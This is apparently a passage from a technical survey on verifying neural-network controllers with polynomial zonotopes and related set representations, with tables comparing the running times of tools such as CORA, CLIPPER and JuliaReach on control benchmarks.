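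Ranges also become harder to compute. Bounding the terms one by one is exact for a zonotope, but for a polynomial it brings back the dependency problem. In the expression for d above, x²/3 − x/6 has the range [−0.021, 0.5], but bounding the two terms separately gives [−0.167, 0.5]. The lower bound on d then falls from −0.188 to −0.333. Kochdumper and colleagues accept this overestimation because computing exact ranges for every unit would take too long. Trapiello and colleagues suggest splitting the symbols' ranges or running an optimiser when the result is too loose.

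A probabilistic program adds another difficulty, which none of these experiments measures. With one draw, the verifier only has to find where a parabola crosses the threshold, but with many draws, the set of dangerous inputs has a curved boundary. Its probability is harder to bound than that of the flat-sided regions that linear bounds produce, so the verifier may still have to divide the input into boxes.

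### Results in feedback loops

Kochdumper and colleagues use the same symbols for a network's input and output when they pass both to the analysis of the physical system, which preserves the link between them after the network call. The table compares their running times in seconds with those of Sherlock and JuliaReach, which converts between Taylor models and zonotopes.

| Problem | Polynomial zonotopes | JuliaReach | Sherlock |
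|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 13 | 2,040 | 30 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 93 | 526 |
| Airplane | 7 | 29 | failed |
| Car-following | 2 | 1 | 4 |

With a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU, polynomial zonotopes again took 2 seconds on the car-following problem, while the Taylor-model tools POLAR and Verisig 2.0 took 312 seconds and 1,512 seconds, respectively. The times for the other tools come from earlier publications and were measured on other computers, so only large differences are very informative.

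The curves do not explain all of this advantage, because preserving the link with straight lines can be enough when the ranges are narrow. In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot describe a tool that uses ordinary zonotopes for both the network and the physical system. They compared it with Verisig 2.0 on the same computer, using problems with smooth activation functions and mostly narrow starting sets. Its precision was generally comparable, and it was at least ten times as fast.

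The most recent comparison, from September 2026, covers 12 problems from the 2025 control competition. Akinwande and colleagues converted them to discrete time, which makes them closer to program loops. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CLIPPER normally stores a box after each step, but switches to linear bounds that reach back to the starting state when a check fails. The table gives times in seconds for six of the problems.

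| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | undecided |
| TORA, first version | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | undecided |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | undecided | undecided |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | undecided | undecided |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | undecided | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Airplane (property false, time to compute the sets) | 12 | 14.6 | undecided | 61.1 | undecided |

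CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems, CORA 8, immrax 7 and CROWN-Reach 4. CORA computed the smallest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. CORA was also faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the set of states turns as the vehicle does. Akinwande and colleagues think that CLIPPER's boxes are subject to the wrapping effect there, and that CLIPPER needs extra splitting to compensate.

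CLIPPER handled two problems that CORA did not, attitude control and the airplane. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the computation CORA's sets require, which grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network. That may be only part of the reason, since Kochdumper and colleagues' version analysed an airplane with 12 state variables in 7 seconds, although in continuous time. The tools also differ in how they split and in whether they use graphics processors, so the comparison cannot show how much curved bounds contribute to their precision.
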